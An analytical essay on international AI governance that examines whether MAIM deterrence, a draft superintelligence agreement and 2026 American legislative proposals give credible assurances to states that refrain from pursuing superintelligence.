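Suppose a government would gain 50 by crossing the line and lose 100 if others disabled its AI projects. It is 90 percent sure of being sabotaged if it crosses. With one rival that has a 15 percent chance of attacking by mistake even if the government complies, crossing adds (0.9 − 0.15) × 100 = 75 to the government's expected loss. That is more than the gain of 50, so the government complies. With four such rivals deciding independently, the chance that at least one attacks a compliant government is about 48 percent. Crossing then adds only 42 to the expected loss, so the government crosses the line.

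### The dispute over where the line is

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. One missing feature is a clear threshold for attack. Established nuclear powers can own nuclear weapons without expecting to be attacked for it, because everyone understands that the trigger is a launch. AI development has no comparable trigger, and a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed to justify sabotage.

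Hendrycks has offered fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human help, as an example of a line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this is very close to activities the plan would allow, such as automated software development. It also argues that the plan is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. The essay favours an earlier line, based on chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power. A compliant state could more easily prove that it had not crossed such a line, but it would have to give up more.

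MIRI's essay lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. They cover the line a state must not cross, the deterrer's ability and will to act, and the target's calculations, but not what happens to a state that doesn't cross the line. Pauly found the same omission in the study of coercion generally. The essay does end by calling for research on deterrence that combines threats with "inducements and credible assurances".

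Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics in September 2025. They defended automated AI research as a usable line and argued that deterrence does not need a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct also work without defining it exactly. Governments could clarify the line through talks, and if those failed, an early act of sabotage would show a state that it had gone too far.

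This is a good defence of the threat, since ambiguity can discourage a wider range of behaviour, but ambiguity also weakens the assurance. A government that leaves foreign power grids alone knows it is nowhere near the line, but one whose developers already use AI to write much of their code does not know how close it is, and might find out only by being sabotaged. The comparison with law also leaves out the courts, which decide what was reasonable after hearing both sides, whereas under MAIM the rival would decide.

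Hendrycks and Khoja add that under MAIM the risk of sabotage deters even if no one knows who carried it out, but an assurance depends on knowing. A training run can go badly for ordinary reasons, so a compliant state whose run failed might suspect a rival that had kept its word, and the rival could not easily prove its innocence. *Refining MAIM* reports that players in tabletop exercises often had the United States and China secretly sabotage each other while both kept developing AI. This evidence comes from only a few games, but if covert sabotage became routine, p and q would move closer together and neither side would gain much by holding back.

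The United States and China would each have some reason for restraint, because the other could sabotage its projects in return. A smaller state that could not retaliate would lack even that protection. The reward is also distant. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will eventually give way to slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence with "negotiated benefit-sharing", but they give no terms or date.

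A leader who held back could cite the danger of losing control of an advanced AI system, which would threaten the leader's own country too. But Wildeford and Delaney warn that domestic opponents might portray an American deal made under threat of sabotage as giving in to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other countries could consider a bid for superintelligence an act of war. That argument would not help the leader, because stopping such a project might look like admitting to an act of war.

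### Protective action in the draft superintelligence agreement

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 sets numerical limits, so a state can usually tell whether it is within them. It also spells out assurances much more fully.

Article XII covers what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI facilities. Any member with credible evidence of forbidden work towards superintelligence could take them against a member or non-member. Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first, except in emergencies.

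Three of the article's nine paragraphs justify, authorise and describe these actions, and another three set out when they must end. The acting state would have to publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping. It would have to stop once the coalition certified that the forbidden work had ceased, or once the target had verifiably surrendered or destroyed the equipment. The article also forbids using the danger as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government, a promise that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi both had reason to want.

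The draft's rule for ending Protective Actions does not cover sanctions, which the draft treats as an earlier step. The article on disputes lets the Executive Council call for sanctions but sets no condition for ending them. A state could comply and see the attacks stop, yet remain under sanctions for years. Having the same certificate end both sanctions and Protective Actions could fix this.

The Council would also struggle to restrain its own members. It would review every Protective Action, but its only initial members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it could act. Each could also veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. If the United States attacked a small state, it could block a finding against itself, and perhaps the certificate that would require it to stop. Other members would have promised not to retaliate against an action that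 met the article's requirements, which removes one reason for an attacker to hesitate. Barring a Council member from voting on its own conduct would be a stronger safeguard, but neither power would readily accept it.

### Disputes, access and changing limits

A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope that this is fast enough for other members to wait for a ruling before they act. The procedure would give some protection to a state that has made an honest mistake, and members could also use it to complain about misuse of Protective Actions. If the Council found a breach, it could require extra monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, but the proposal does not tie the response to the size of the breach.

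Members would have 120 days to register all their large clusters of AI chips, but the articles offer no amnesty to a state whose register revealed past smuggling. A member that found a forbidden training run on its own territory would have to stop and report it, also without any promise of leniency.

In return, members could keep using AI chips under supervision, and sales of chips between members would normally go ahead. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's unanimous approval. Council members would fund the agreement's regular budget, so smaller members would not have to pay for it, but the agreement would not create a fund to cover smaller members' compliance costs.

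Even if a member obeyed every rule, its chip owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not reliably verify. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would also need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A government might accept these precautions, but it should count them as harms that compliance cannot prevent.

The demand could grow as well. The technical body's director-general could tighten the computing limits at once for thirty days if waiting would be dangerous. The Council could then make the change permanent, and could also amend the agreement without other members' consent. This flexibility is there because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24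 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this progress, but a small state still could not know what limit it would face in five years.

### What the draft offers states outside it

A non-member normally could not buy AI chips from members. It could still rent computing power in their monitored data centres, though, according to the commentary on the draft, members could withdraw this too. A non-member could also face Protective Actions, and would get the same promise as members about when they must end. But it could not use the dispute procedure, which is open only to members.

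The commentary presents the ability to own chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. A non-member that used a medium-sized cluster only for medical software would therefore have no clear promise of safety. It would be much safer if it joined or kept its clusters below the draft's threshold of 16 H100 chips or their equivalent.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to move its large clusters and chipmaking equipment to places under Council-approved control, or make them permanently unusable. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after it left. A government would at least know these terms before it joined. But the draft makes no exception for a state that leaves because a rival has cheated. That state would have to give up its own equipment while the rival's secret project continued.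 It is also hard to see who would make the United States or China obey the rule.

### American proposals from 2026

Three prominent American proposals from the second half of 2026 would mostly restrain American developers or call for help from the US government. A domestic law need not reassure foreign governments, but these proposals are still relevant because they affect what an American president could promise.

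*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading AI laboratories. The government could block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

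None of these measures includes a promise to foreign states that hold back. But a president who could legally block a training run could offer to block one in exchange for Chinese restraint, without having to persuade a company to cooperate. The waiting period also concerns AI systems that help build their successors, the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja want states to deter. China could adopt a matching rule, and inspectors might then check compliance with both.

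More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could eventually help states verify each other's restraint. But the signatories cannot commit their government to anything, so most of the six questions do not yet apply to the letter.

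Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. According to the Reason magazine article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

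### Results and closest calls

| Question | MAIM | Draft agreement, for members | Draft agreement, for non-members | American proposals of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the demand limited? | Mostly limited to bids for dominance, but the line is unclear | Clear numbers, which the Council can change | The same limits, with no formal say in them | No demand on foreign states |
| Who could punish a compliant state? | Any capable rival that misjudges it | Any member that misreads the evidence | The same, and members would refuse to sell it chips | Does not apply |
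| What binds the coercer? | Fear of sabotage in return | Written rules for ending attacks, but not sanctions | The same rules, without access to the dispute procedure | The bills would bind American developers |
| What reward arrives, and when? | Shared benefits at some later date | Supervised use and purchase of chips while it remains a member | Rented computing power, which members could withdraw | Possible American restraint, whatever others do |
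| What happens after a minor breach? | Perhaps limited sabotage as a warning | Five days to explain, then the Council decides | No set procedure | Does not apply |
| How does a leader explain compliance? | As avoiding a loss of control, though critics may call it blackmail | As accepting the same ceiling as the United States and China | With difficulty, as it never agreed to the rules | By pointing to American limits, if they become law |

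The hardest question about MAIM is whether a compliant state would be safe. Its supporters can fairly say that a state with no automated AI research would have little to fear, and that the threat implies this. They also recommend talks about which projects are permitted and inspections to settle doubtful cases. But MAIM lacks a promise by each government to leave permitted projects alone. If the United States and China exchanged that promise and let inspectors judge suspected breaches, MAIM would do much better on the test, at least for those two countries.

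It is hard to judge how much assurance the draft agreement's rules on ending Protective Actions would provide. They are more specific than most coercive assurances, but the states they restrain would also control the review. Their credibility would therefore depend heavily on whether those states had the reputation for restraint that Cebul and colleagues recommend for powerful coercers.

Access to chips would reward a country that had none, but a country with a large cluster would mainly be keeping chips it already owned. The coalition would need to offer that country something more, such as payment for moving its chips to a monitored site.

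The American ban is the hardest of the domestic measures to judge. Other countries would benefit from it whether or not they held back, so it would not be a reward for restraint. But it could make restraint safer by reducing the chance that the United States would gain a decisive lead over a state that stopped. In the earlier example, a government defied the coalition because it thought complying would raise a rival's chance of a decisive lead by five percentage points. If the rival were the United States and a ban reduced that figure to one point, the expected loss would fall from 25 to 5. The total loss from complying would then be 55, less than the 60 the threat was worth, so the government would comply, provided it trusted later Congresses not to repeal the ban.
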